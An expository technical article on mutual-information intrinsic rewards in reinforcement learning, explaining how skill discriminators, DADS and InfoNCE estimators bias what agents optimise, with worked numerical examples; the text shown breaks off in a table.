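# What agents optimise when mutual information is estimated by neural networks

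## What is the agent meant to maximise?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (such as the angles of a robot's joints or the position of a character in a game), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. Usually a person writes the reward for a particular task. The agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own experience, with no outside task. Designers use intrinsic rewards in the hope that the agent will learn abilities that prove useful later.

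Many intrinsic rewards are based on mutual information (MI), a quantity from information theory that measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For example, designers might reward an agent when an observer could tell, from the place it reached, which of several behaviours it had set out to perform. Nobody can calculate MI exactly in any but the smallest environments, so a neural network estimates it. The agent learns only from this estimate, which can differ a good deal from the MI in the designers' equations.

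### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is before anyone looks:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, or 0.693 nats. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.325 nats, because its outcome is mostly predictable. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y.

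KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions p and q agree and positive otherwise, and the standard lower bounds on mutual information rely on this. Swapping p and q generally changes the value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

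Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables, p(x,y), and the distribution the pair would have if the variables were unrelated, p(x)p(y). Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write it as an average:

I(X;Y) = average over pairs (x,y) of log [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

The term inside the average is the log-ratio of a single pair of values. It is positive when the two values occur together more often than they would if X and Y were independent, and negative when they occur together less often. The average of these log-ratios is the mutual information, which is never negative, even though single log-ratios can be well below zero. Mutual information is also the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of the other, and this amount is the same in both directions: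 I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

### Skills, and an example with two cells

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in state s. To get several behaviours from one network, designers add an input z, called the skill, so the policy becomes π(a|s,z). At the start of each episode (one run of the environment), the program draws z, a label or a vector, from a distribution p(z), called the skill prior, and keeps it fixed until the episode ends.

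Designers usually fix the prior over skills. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) described a method that could learn it, but when *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) tried that method on a simulated running robot, the learned prior soon drew only a handful of skills. The later paper's own method kept the prior uniform. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that a uniform prior is in principle no limitation if skills come from a continuous range, because a policy can reproduce the effect of any other prior by relabelling them.

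Suppose an agent has two equally likely skills, A and B, and each episode ends in one of two cells. Each skill reaches its own cell 90% of the time and the other cell 10% of the time.

| Skill | Cell reached | Joint probability | Probability if unrelated | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A's cell | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.588 |
| A | B's cell | 0.05 | 0.25 | −1.609 |
| B | A's cell | 0.05 | 0.25 | −1.609 |
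| B | B's cell | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.588 |

An observer's uncertainty about the skill is 0.693 nats before seeing the cell and 0.325 nats after. The mutual information is the difference, 0.368 nats. Averaging the log-ratios gives the same answer, since 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368. If both skills always reached their own cells, the mutual information would be 0.693 nats.

### Three quantities that designers choose

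The most common objective is the mutual information between skill and state, I(Z;S). It is large when the skills lead to many different states and the skill can be inferred from the state it led to. Gregor and colleagues give an example with three options (their word for skills), where the first always ends in one state and the other two always end in another. They argue that this agent has only two things it can do, and the calculation supports this. If the program draws the first option half the time, the mutual information is 0.693 nats, the entropy of a fair choice between two. Drawing all three equally often gives slightly less, 0.637 nats.

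Methods differ in which state they use as S. Gregor and colleagues use the final state, while Eysenbach and colleagues use every state along the way. *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2019) uses the next state, given the present one, so a skill has to be evident in how the agent moves. In recent theory, S is often the state at a random stopping time. Its distribution under a skill is the average of the state distributions at steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, weighted by (1−γ)γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later steps count.

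One reason to want such skills is mathematical. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that, under some assumptions, the skills that maximise mutual information give the best distribution of states from which to start learning when an adversary picks the eventual task. This guarantee is about the worst case and doesn't establish how well the skills suit the tasks that people are likely to set.

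Empowerment, the second quantity, is the mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow, when the agent chooses actions to make that information as large as possible. It measures how much the agent could control from a given state. Ji and colleagues call this potential empowerment and distinguish it from effective empowerment, the amount a given set of skills achieves. In the two-cell world, the current skills achieve 0.368 nats, while the potential is 0.693 nats if the agent could learn to reach either cell without fail. Skill-learning methods maximise effective empowerment, which can never exceed potential empowerment. *Active Inference* (2026) adds that if the calculation uses the agent's own beliefs about its environment, the result is how much control the agent believes it has, which may be more or less than it really has.

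A third objective is the mutual information between two parts of the state, with no skills or actions involved. In *Mutual Information State Intrinsic Control*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2021) rewarded a simulated robot arm for the mutual information between the positions of its gripper and an object. This quantity is zero if the object never moves, because its position then has no entropy, or if the object moves independently of the gripper. It rises when the two move together, and the arm learned to pick the object up without any task reward.

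Here the designers decide which variables matter, as they still do in more recent work. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents in Crafter, a survival game, and counted only control over the agent's inventory. If they had included health and hunger, a skill that reliably lowered the agent's health would also have counted as control.

### Why nobody computes it exactly

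In the two-cell world, four probabilities are enough to calculate the mutual information. A realistic environment has far too many states to list, and the probabilities are unknown. Mohamed and Rezende point out that calculating empowerment requires the environment's transition probabilities, and that the standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, in effect runs through every state. In Crafter, for example, the agent has 17 actions, so there are about two trillion sequences of ten actions, and each observation consists of 1,345 numbers. For skills, the unknown quantity is p(z|s), the probability that a given skill was running when the agent reached state s. Eysenbach and colleagues note that calculating it exactly would require integrating over all states and skills. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) describes the general problem as having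 samples but not the distributions they come from.

The mutual information an agent estimates can also change as it learns, because the distribution of states it visits depends on its policy. A statistician estimating the dependence between height and weight does not have this problem, because collecting more data does not change that dependence. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott et al., 2020) points out that the usual methods replace the unknown distributions with those the current policy produces, so the reward keeps changing with the agent's behaviour.

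The two-cell world shows how this happens even with perfect estimates. If skill A improves until it always reaches its own cell, skill B's reward rises even though B behaves exactly as before. Only skill B now leads to B's cell, so the log-ratio for B in that cell rises from 0.588 to 0.693.

### From the quantity to the behaviour

Designers make four substitutions between the mutual information as defined mathematically and the agent's actual behaviour, and each can introduce its own error.

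1. A bound takes the place of the exact mutual information. Typically a network supplies an approximation q(z|s) to the unknown p(z|s), and the result falls short of the true value by the average KL divergence between them. If the network assigned 70% to the right skill in the two-cell world, where the truth is 90%, the bound would be 0.252 nats instead of 0.368. A poor network can thus make a well-separated pair of skills look worse than it is.

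2. An estimate from samples takes the place of the bound. A lower bound holds for averages over the whole distribution, and an estimate from a limited batch can land above the true value. Run each of the two skills five times. There is about a one-in-three chance that all ten episodes end in the right cell. A network that fits those ten episodes perfectly would then be certain of every skill, and the estimated "lower bound" would come out at 0.693 nats, nearly twice the true mutual information. Some estimators have a worse problem: Poole and colleagues show that the value MINE (an estimator that trains a network to score pairs) computes from samples is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

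3. A reward per step takes the place of the estimate. Mutual information describes a whole distribution, but a learning agent needs a number for each state it enters, so it receives something like the log-ratio of that one state and its skill. Details of the payment then matter. If the agent collects it at every step, skills that part early earn more than skills that part late, even when their final states are equally easy to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues computed each reward from just two adjacent states, rescaled it and clipped it to lie between 0 and 1. The same clip applied to the log-ratios in the two-cell world would turn the penalty of −1.609 for the wrong cell into zero and lift the average from 0.368 to 0.529, which is no longer the mutual information of anything in the example.

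4. A learned policy takes the place of the best one. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns the most reward and may stop well short of it. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no guarantee of convergence outside small, exactly solvable cases. The policy also gathers the data on which the network trains, so an agent can settle on what it already does and never visit the states that would have shown it something better.

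An estimator artifact is a feature of the reward, or of the resulting behaviour, that the exact mutual information would not have produced. Odd behaviour alone does not prove that there is an artifact. In the two-cell world, the exact value is 0.368 nats whether the cells are side by side or at opposite ends of a maze, because the formula depends on probabilities and not on distance. An agent that chose neighbouring cells would be maximising the objective as written, and even a perfect estimator would not reward it for going further.

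## What does a skill discriminator reward?

A skill discriminator is a network that estimates q(z|s), the probability of each skill z given the state s that the agent reached. The agent gets a high reward when the network assigns a high probability to the skill that was running.

### The Barber–Agakov bound

The log-ratio of a skill and a state equals log p(z|s) − log p(z). The program knows p(z), because it draws the skills itself, but it has to use the network's output in place of p(z|s), which leaves an error term:

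log p(z|s) = log q(z|s) + log [p(z|s) / q(z|s)]

Now average both sides over the skills and states that the agent produces, writing E[·] for such an average. In each state, the last term averages to the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the network's. Subtracting log p(z) and rearranging gives

E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)] = I(Z;S) − E[KL(p(z|s) ‖ q(z|s))]

The program can estimate the left side from samples. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the left side is a lower bound on the mutual information. The two are equal when the network's probabilities are correct in every state the agent visits. Poole and colleagues credit the bound to Barber and Agakov (2003) and point out that it's often impossible to evaluate, because it requires the entropy of the variable the network predicts. Skill learning avoids this problem because the designers choose the skill prior and therefore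 know its entropy. For 30 equally likely skills, the entropy is log 30, or 3.40 nats.

In the two-cell world, each skill reaches its own cell 90% of the time. The average reward varies with the probability that the discriminator assigns to each cell's usual skill, as follows.

| Probability assigned | Average reward (nats) | Gap (nats) | Reward in the right cell minus reward in the wrong cell |
|---|---|---|---|
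| 50% | 0 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.252 | 0.116 | 0.847 |
| 90% (exact) | 0.368 | 0 | 2.197 |
| 99% | 0.224 | 0.144 | 4.595 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.367 | 6.907 |

At 70%, the missing 0.116 nats is the KL term, 0.9 log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3). Overconfidence also lowers the average reward. A discriminator at 99.9% gives a reward of 0.692 nats for each success, but the one episode in ten that ends in the wrong cell gets −6.215 nats, which cancels nearly all the reward from the other nine.

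### The training loop in VIC and DIAYN

Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), the method of Gregor and colleagues, repeats five steps.

1. The program draws a skill z from the prior p(z).
2. The agent follows the policy π(a|s,z) until the episode ends in a final state.
3. The program adjusts the discriminator to assign a higher probability to z in that final state. This is ordinary supervised learning, since the program knows which skill it drew.
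4. The program computes the reward, log q(z|s) − log p(z).
5. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of this reward.

The policy and the discriminator are trained to increase the same quantity, so they are not adversaries. In 2016, Gregor and colleagues trained both on a small grid where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after one step in five. With a linear model, the agent learned 30 skills, each of which led to its own small area. Training failed when they replaced the linear model with neural networks. Gregor and colleagues suspected that the reward was too noisy and changed too much as the agent learned. They got training to work by holding the reward fixed while the policy learned, then holding the policy fixed while the discriminator learned. With a continuous range of skills, only some runs succeeded.

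*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach et al.) introduced DIAYN, which keeps the loop but scores every state, so the agent receives a reward at each step and not only at the end. If every episode lasts T steps, the expected total reward is T times the difference between two quantities: the mutual information between the skill and the state at a randomly chosen step, and the KL gap. Maximising the expected total therefore maximises a lower bound on that mutual information.

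When episodes can end early, as they do for a simulated hopping robot that falls over, a skill that is harder to identify can earn more total reward. With 50 skills, the reward is at most log 50, or about 3.9 nats, per step. A skill that the discriminator recognises perfectly but that ends in a fall after 200 steps therefore earns about 780 nats. Standing still is harder to identify and might earn only 1 nat per step, but over 1,000 steps it earns 1,000 nats.

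The term −log p(z) produces this preference for long episodes, and Eysenbach and colleagues include it partly for that reason. It is constant when the prior is uniform, but without it every reward would be zero or negative, and the best policy would end the episode as soon as possible. They argue that the constant keeps the reward from being negative whenever the discriminator does better than chance, which is true on average but not at every step. Even the exact discriminator in the two-cell world gives −1.609 for the wrong cell.

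DIAYN also rewards random actions. Its full objective is I(Z;S) + H(A|S,Z), where the second term is the entropy of the agent's actions given the state and skill. The experiments scale this term by 0.1. DIAYN therefore doesn't maximise mutual information alone, even with an exact discriminator. If two skills divide a grid into equal halves, the mutual information is 0.693 nats wherever the border runs, but near the border each skill must act less randomly to avoid crossing it. The preference for short borders, such as doorways, therefore comes from the entropy term rather than the discriminator.

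In a 2018 test with a point moving in a box, a small entropy term produced skills that travelled far in different directions but left large areas unvisited. Increasing the term spread the skills over more of the box, until they became too random to tell apart.

### What the policy learns from an exact discriminator

Because the reward shifts whenever the policy changes, it might seem that the agent is chasing the wrong target even with an exact discriminator. The gradient, meaning the direction in which small changes to the policy raise a quantity fastest, shows that it isn't. With a fixed prior, the gradient of the mutual information has two parts:

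∇I(Z;S) = Σ p(z) ∇p(s|z) [log p(z|s) − log p(z)] + Σ p(z,s) ∇log p(z|s)

The first sum is the effect of the policy visiting different states while the reward for each state stays the same. A policy-gradient algorithm, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, estimates exactly this sum. The second sum is the effect of the rewards changing. It is zero because, in any one state, the average of ∇log p(z|s) over skills equals the gradient of Σ p(z|s), and that sum is always one. Kwon (2020) derives the same cancellation in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* for the case where the prior changes too.

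This holds in the two-cell world, where improving both skills from 90% to 91% raises the mutual information by about 0.022 nats, which is 0.01 times the 2.197 in the table's last column.

With an imperfect discriminator, the average reward is the mutual information minus the KL gap, so the policy can increase it either by making its skills easier to tell apart or by matching its behaviour to the discriminator's existing predictions. The bound limits the average reward but not its gradient. Discriminators at 70% and at 99% both understate the mutual information, but the incentive to reach the right cell is too weak with the first (0.847) and more than twice the correct size with the second (4.595).

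The discriminator's errors can also change which behaviour the agent prefers. Suppose that only skill A ever visits two rooms, X and Y. Since either room identifies the skill with certainty, an exact discriminator would give 0.693 nats in both. If the network assigns skill A 95% in X and 70% in Y, the rewards are 0.642 and 0.336, and the agent drifts towards X for no reason found in the objective. The network then sees more of X and less of Y. (In a state it has never met, a discriminator can do little better than guess.)

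An old discriminator also discourages the agent from swapping its two skills' destinations. The swap itself leaves the mutual information unchanged, because the formula doesn't depend on which label goes with which cell. If both skills become perfectly reliable but switch cells, the mutual information is 0.693 nats, while a discriminator trained before the switch gives a reward of −1.609 in every episode. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to keep whatever labels it happened to learn first.

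A discriminator trained on replayed data can be out of date even when it fits that data perfectly. Many algorithms store past experience and train on it repeatedly because new experience is hard to collect, particularly with physical machines. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adapted skill learning to stored data and tested it on a small four-legged robot. Suppose half the stored episodes in the two-cell world come from the start of training, when each skill chose its cell at random, and half come from the present 90% policy. Across all the stored episodes, each skill reached its own cell 70% of the time. A network that fits this data exactly will therefore assign 70% probability to the skill that matches the cell, and the present policy's average reward will be 0.252 nats.

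### Why the average reward cannot be too high

All these errors lower the average reward. The proof needs only the inequality log x ≤ x − 1. In any state,

−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(z|s) log [q(z|s)/p(z|s)] ≤ Σ p(z|s) [q(z|s)/p(z|s) − 1] ≤ 0

The middle expression is at most Σ q(z|s) − 1, which is zero because the network's probabilities sum to one. Averaging over states gives E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)] ≤ I(Z;S). This bound holds however q was obtained. A discriminator that is stale, untrained or copied from a different robot may give far too little reward, but its average reward cannot exceed the current mutual information.

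The guarantee rests on several conditions.

The network's outputs must sum to one. If they summed to two, the average reward could exceed the mutual information by up to log 2, or 0.693 nats. If the network could output arbitrary scores, there would be no limit on the excess.

The program must calculate the reward using the same prior p(z) that it samples skills from. A wrong p(z) adds another KL divergence to the reward, with a positive sign. Designers rarely make this mistake because they specify the prior themselves.

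For the bound to apply to the current policy, the reward must be averaged over episodes that come from that policy and that the discriminator has not already fitted. A discriminator that learned from ten episodes to put all its probability on one skill each time could score perfectly on those ten, but its average reward on new episodes would be minus infinity, because it would eventually assign zero probability to the skill that was running. Averaging over stored episodes gives a bound for the mixture of older policies that produced them, which may have had more mutual information than the current policy.

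The bound applies to the average reward across all skills, so a single skill can receive more than the true mutual information. Suppose the discriminator in the two-cell world assigns skill A a probability of 95% in A's cell and 50% in B's cell. Skill A then receives 0.578 nats on average, while skill B receives −0.230. The average across both skills is 0.174 nats, which is still below the true mutual information of 0.368.

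With a fixed prior, the program keeps practising both skills, and the discriminator can correct itself. A learned prior makes the imbalance worse. In the VIC-style rule that Eysenbach and colleagues tested, the program draws each skill in proportion to the exponential of its average log q(z|s). It would draw A 69% of the time, even though the two skills are equally reliable, and B would get less practice and less data. That helps explain why the learned prior collapsed in their experiment.

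*Learning More Skills Through Optimistic Exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) converts the average reward into an effective number of skills by taking its exponential. With a uniform prior over N skills, a discriminator that guesses gives a count of one and a perfect one gives N. The same two-cell behaviour yields 1.44 skills with the exact discriminator and 1.29 with the 70% one. Because of the guarantee, a measured count does not overstate the effective number of skills, apart from sampling error. However, a rise in the count may come from a better discriminator, with no change in what the agent does.

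### DADS puts an approximation in the denominator

Mutual information can also measure how well the skill predicts the state, the reverse of what a discriminator does. In a 2020 survey of skill-learning methods, Campos and colleagues listed seven that predict the skill and one that predicts the state. The exception was Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills (DADS), the method of *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*. Its target is the information between the skill and the next state s′, given the current state s:

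I(S′;Z|S) = E[log p(s′|s,z) − log p(s′|s)]

In DADS, a network q(s′|s,z) learns to predict the next state under each skill. A planner can later use it to try out sequences of skills before the robot moves. Replacing p(s′|s,z) with the network gives a lower bound for the same reason as before, but p(s′|s) is also unknown. This subtracted term is the overall distribution of next states, which depends on the environment and on every skill, whereas in VIC and DIAYN the subtracted term was a prior the designers chose.

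DADS approximates it by drawing L skills from the prior and averaging the network's predictions for them. Calling that average m(s′|s), the expected reward becomes

I(S′;Z|S) − E[KL(p(s′|s,z) ‖ q(s′|s,z))] + E[KL(p(s′|s) ‖ m(s′|s))]

Errors in the first network lower the reward, and errors in the subtracted term raise it, so the total may be above or below the true value. *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* acknowledges in an appendix that the inequality for the subtracted term "goes the wrong way", and calls the result an improper lower bound.

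One source of the excess is that m weights skills by the prior, p(z), when it should use p(z|s), the probability that each skill is running in state s. Suppose skill A always walks into the left half of a room and skill B into the right half. Once the agent is on the left, its position already identifies the skill, so the next state adds nothing and the true conditional information is zero. DADS nevertheless compares A's step with the step its network predicts B would take from the same spot. Skill B has never been there, so the network is extrapolating. The agent receives up to 0.693 nats of reward if the network predicts a clearly different step for B, and none if it predicts the same step.

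If the set of skills is finite and m includes all of them, the earlier proof limits how far DADS's average reward can exceed its stated target, I(S′;Z|S). Multiplying q(s′|s,z) by p(z) and dividing by m(s′|s) gives probabilities over skills that sum to one, so DADS is using a normalised discriminator that takes both the current and the next state. The average reward therefore can't exceed I(Z;S,S′), which equals I(S′;Z|S) + I(Z;S). The excess is at most I(Z;S), the information that the current state already gives about the skill.

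Continuous skills remove this limit, because the program can only sample some of them. The published experiments used 500. Suppose one skill in a thousand would produce a step like the current one. The correct log-ratio is then about log 1000, or 6.9 nats. But there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 samples resembles the current skill, and then m is close to zero and the reward can be far larger. For a simulated humanoid with five-dimensional skills, 500 samples are equivalent to a grid with fewer than four values per dimension. Poole and colleagues identify the same issue in a related pair of bounds, where including the true pair in the denominator gives a lower bound and leaving it out gives an upper bound. DADS leaves out the true pair, because it draws its comparison skills independently of the current one.

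*Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* defends the approximation for walking robots by arguing that a useful gait should work from any state, so any skill might be running in any state. The method also hides the robot's position on the floor from the prediction network, which removes one clue to the skill. Training another network to approximate p(z|s) instead would still leave an improper bound. Drawing a new skill at every step would make the prior correct, but it "significantly throttles the learning" and produced no useful skills in the experiments.

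Some of DADS's errors act in the opposite direction and may help. DADS rescales each movement by the spread of movements in the batch, and its network then predicts the result with bell curves of fixed width. Suppose two skills' steps always differ by a tenth of that spread, with most of the variation coming from the different states in which the steps begin. The exact mutual information is 0.693 nats, because the two skills never take the same step from the same state. But the fixed-width curves overlap almost completely, so the reward is only about 0.0025 nats. If the steps differ by three times the spread, the reward rises to 0.68 nats. The estimate therefore rewards skills for moving apart, although the exact mutual information doesn't depend on the distance between their steps.

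Campos and colleagues addressed a different weakness, which is that the reward changes during training. Their method fixes a distribution of states in advance, trains a network on it to predict which states belong to each skill, and only then trains the policy, using a fixed reward. The states to cover must be supplied first, for example by a separate exploration policy. Finding new states is still difficult, but it no longer depends on the skill reward.

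### VIC without skill labels

In a second version of VIC, Gregor and colleagues don't set the number of skills. They treat the whole trajectory of states and actions as the skill. A second network predicts the agent's action at each step from the history up to that step and the final observation. The reward is the sum of log q(a|history, final state) − log π(a|history) over the episode, which is high when the final state makes the agent's actions easier to predict. In a four-room grid of 25 by 25 cells, the agent reached an estimated 6.0 nats, equivalent to about 403 different final states.

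Kwon showed that this reward leaves something out when the environment is random. The mutual information between a trajectory and its final state has two components, one for the agent's choices and one for the environment's responses:

I(trajectory; final state) = Σ I(action; final state | history) + Σ I(next state; final state | history, action)

This version of VIC rewards only the first. In a deterministic environment the second is zero, because the action determines the next state. In a random environment it's positive, because where the agent ends up depends partly on chance. The average reward is still a lower bound on the mutual information, but the shortfall differs between routes and grows with each random step, which puts long routes at a disadvantage.

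This example uses the probabilities from Kwon's one-dimensional test, where an action moves the agent in the intended direction 70% of the time and in the opposite direction 30%. The agent chooses left or right with equal probability and stops after one step.

| Outcome | Probability | Action part (nats) | Environment part (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves as intended | 0.7 | 0.336 | 0.357 | 0.693 |
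| Moves the other way | 0.3 | −0.511 | 1.204 | 0.693 |
| Average | | 0.082 | 0.611 | 0.693 |

The original reward averages 0.082 nats, and Kwon's full mutual information is 0.693.

In 2020, Kwon proposed two corrections that train models of the environment to estimate the missing part. The first predicts the probability of each possible next state, with and without knowledge of the final state, and requires the designers to know how many states exist. The second avoids that requirement by adding random noise to each state and fitting a mixture of ten bell curves. The noise has to be small compared with the distance between states, but too little makes training unstable. Kwon left the choice of how much to add to later work.

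In deterministic grids, the original and both corrections quickly reached the maximum. In small random environments, both corrections reached it, but the original settled below it. Kwon then used a random grid with 35 rooms, where the agent's moves failed 30% of the time. The original never reached the far rooms, and the second correction reached all of them.

Both corrections lose the guarantee against excessive reward because, like DADS, they subtract the logarithm of a learned distribution. Here that distribution is the model that predicts the next state without knowing the final one, and its errors raise the estimate. Kwon shows that the estimate converges to the true value as all the models become accurate, but before then it may be too high or too low.

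It's also debatable whether the missing part was an error. The trajectory fully determines its final state, so the mutual information in Kwon's analysis equals the entropy of the final state, whatever caused the variation. If the agent in the one-step example always pressed left, its choices would carry no information and the original reward would be zero. The corrected reward would still average 0.611 nats, all from the environment's randomness. The cancellation that made the discriminator's gradient exact also applies to the action part alone, so with an accurate network, the original algorithm maximises the information that passes through the agent's choices. Whether its neglect of distant rooms counts as an estimator artifact depends on whether the designers wanted to maximise that information or the entropy of the final state.

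Kwon's main comparison can't settle this, because it scores the algorithms by the entropy of their final states, which the corrections maximise. A further test in the 35-room grid is more independent of that measure. Kwon added an outside reward of 100 for one special room and 1 for any other, with a small penalty per step. The original algorithm went to the nearest room, while the corrected one learned to head for the special room and to take the closest ordinary room when bad luck made the special room unreachable.

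In an experiment by Gregor and colleagues, by contrast, the agent could change the values of two handwritten digits, and after each change the environment picked a random image of the new digit. The original algorithm measured 4.6 nats of control, almost exactly the natural logarithm of 100, the number of digit pairs the agent could produce. Each digit had 60,000 possible images, so the entropy of the final state could be as high as 22 nats, mostly from the choice of image, which the agent couldn't influence.

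## What does InfoNCE measure?

The guarantee on a discriminator's average reward requires probabilities that sum to one over all skills. A network can easily meet this condition for 50 labels, but it is much harder when the network has to predict a camera image or a long vector, because the sum then runs over every possible value. InfoNCE (information noise-contrastive estimation) replaces the full sum with a small sample. It trains a network called a critic, f(z,s), to score how well a skill z and a state s belong together. The score can be any number, and InfoNCE compares the true pair's score with the scores of random alternatives.

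### A guessing game with K candidates

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced InfoNCE. It trained networks on speech, images and text to pick the true continuation from a set of candidates. When the candidates are skills, the task has five steps.

1. The agent follows skill z₁ and reaches state s.
2. The program draws K − 1 more skills from the prior, ignoring the state. These are the negatives.
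3. The critic scores all K candidates against s.
4. The program exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which turns them into probabilities.
5. Training adjusts the critic to give z₁ a higher probability.

The InfoNCE estimate is the average of log R over many such games, where

R = exp f(z₁,s) / [(1/K) Σ exp f(z_j,s)]

and the sum includes the true skill. R is K times the probability that the network gives to the true candidate. If the network can only guess, that probability is 1/K and log R is zero. A probability cannot exceed one, so R cannot exceed K and log R cannot exceed log K. With 256 candidates, the estimate therefore stays below 5.55 nats however large the mutual information is.

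By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given candidate is the true one is its ratio p(z|s)/p(z) divided by the sum of these ratios over all K candidates. The best critic is therefore the log of this ratio, up to an offset that doesn't affect the comparison between candidates. Van den Oord and colleagues point out that this optimum doesn't depend on the number of negatives.

In the two-cell world, suppose K = 2 and skill A has ended in its own cell. The single negative is equally likely to be A or B. If it is B, the best critic gives the true candidate a probability of 90%, and log R is log(2 × 0.9), or 0.588 nats. If it is another A, the two candidates are identical, each gets 50%, and log R is zero. So the same success can earn different rewards depending on which negative the program draws.

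When the skills form a short list, the program can avoid repeated candidates by comparing each skill exactly once. If the skills are also equally likely, the network's probabilities are those of an ordinary discriminator, and log R is the reward that DIAYN uses. Random negatives become useful when there are too many possible values to list.

In their 2018 reinforcement-learning experiments, van den Oord and colleagues added the InfoNCE loss to an existing agent's training so that its network would learn better features from the screen. Performance improved in four of five three-dimensional games. They didn't reward the agent for a high estimate. Whether the estimate equals the mutual information hardly matters for learning features, but it matters much more when the estimate is the reward.

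### From an approximate argument to a proof

The 2018 paper claimed that the estimate is a lower bound on mutual information and supported the claim with an approximation. With the best critic in place, the loss (log K minus the estimate) is

E log [1 + (p(z₁)/p(z₁|s)) Σ p(z_j|s)/p(z_j)]

where the sum runs over the negatives. Each term of the sum averages one, so van den Oord and colleagues replaced the whole sum with K − 1. They then showed that the result is at least log K − I(Z;S).

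The approximation makes the loss too high, because the logarithm curves downwards and replacing a random quantity inside it by its average makes the result larger. A minimum for the approximate loss therefore isn't necessarily a minimum for the real one. For the two-cell world with K = 2, the approximation gives an estimate of 0.116 nats, while the best critic achieves 0.184. The approximation improves as K grows, as van den Oord and colleagues note, but the argument still isn't a proof.

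Poole and colleagues supplied one in 2019. They start from a bound that holds for any positive score R, including one that depends on the negatives:

I(Z;S) ≥ 1 + E[log R] − E₀[R]

Here E is the average when z₁ is the true skill, and E₀ is the average when all K candidates are unrelated to the state. The bound follows from log x ≤ x − 1, the inequality that also limits a discriminator's reward. Let R be the fraction from the guessing game. When no candidate is related to the state, none has an advantage, so each receives an average probability of 1/K, and E₀[R] is exactly one. The two ones cancel, leaving I(Z;S) ≥ E[log R]. This holds for any critic and any K. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) still uses the approximate derivation from 2018, which reaches the same, correct conclusion.

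InfoNCE is also directly linked to discriminators, as *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) makes explicit. One way to guess the skill is to draw K skills from the prior and choose one using the critic's probabilities. Averaged over all possible draws, this procedure gives every skill a probability, and these probabilities sum to one, so the procedure is a discriminator and the Barber–Agakov bound applies to it. InfoNCE takes the logarithm before averaging over the draws, which can only lower the result.

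The proof requires negatives from the correct distribution. When the program compares skills, it can draw negatives from the prior it already uses. It can also fix a skill and compare K candidate states, in which case the negatives should come from the states that the current policy visits across all its skills. If they come from some other distribution π(s), the estimate can exceed the mutual information by up to KL(p(s)‖π(s)).

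Suppose every skill now leads to the same new room, but the negatives are old states the agent recorded elsewhere. The mutual information is zero because the room is the same for every skill. The critic can still distinguish the true state from the negatives every time by detecting the new room, so the estimate approaches log K.

The choice of negatives also mattered in the original speech experiments. When van den Oord and colleagues used recordings from several speakers and stopped drawing negatives from the current recording, accuracy at identifying speech sounds from the learned features fell from 64.6% to 57.3%. This is probably because the network could then find the right answer by recognising the voice.

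### The quantity that the best critic reaches

*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) proves that InfoNCE's highest possible value is a K-way Jensen–Shannon divergence, not the mutual information. Even the best possible critic would therefore not recover the mutual information, including when it is well below log K.

To define it, fix a state s and imagine K kinds of list. In a list of kind k, the skill in position k comes from p(z|s), and the others come from the prior. Let P_k be the distribution of such lists, and M the average of the K distributions. The divergence is

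D_K = (1/K) Σ KL(P_k ‖ M)

averaged over states. Each term measures how far lists with the true skill in a known position differ from lists in which it could be anywhere. D_K is the mutual information between the position of the true skill and the contents of the list. That explains the ceiling again, since K equally likely positions have an entropy of log K.

The missing part is also a KL divergence. Let P₀ be the distribution of lists in which all K skills come from the prior. Then, again averaging over states,

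I(Z;S) = D_K + KL(M ‖ P₀)

The last term measures how much a list that contains a true skill in an unknown position differs from a list that contains none. The InfoNCE task doesn't require distinguishing the two, because every list in it contains a true skill. The term is zero only when the state carries no information about the skill, so InfoNCE underestimates any nonzero mutual information at every finite K.

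The two-cell world shows how quickly the shortfall shrinks. All the ceilings in the table are above the true mutual information of 0.368 nats.

| K | Ceiling, log K (nats) | Best InfoNCE value (nats) | Shortfall (nats) | Average reward in the right cell minus the wrong cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.184 | 0.184 | 1.099 |
| 4 | 1.386 | 0.281 | 0.087 | 1.711 |
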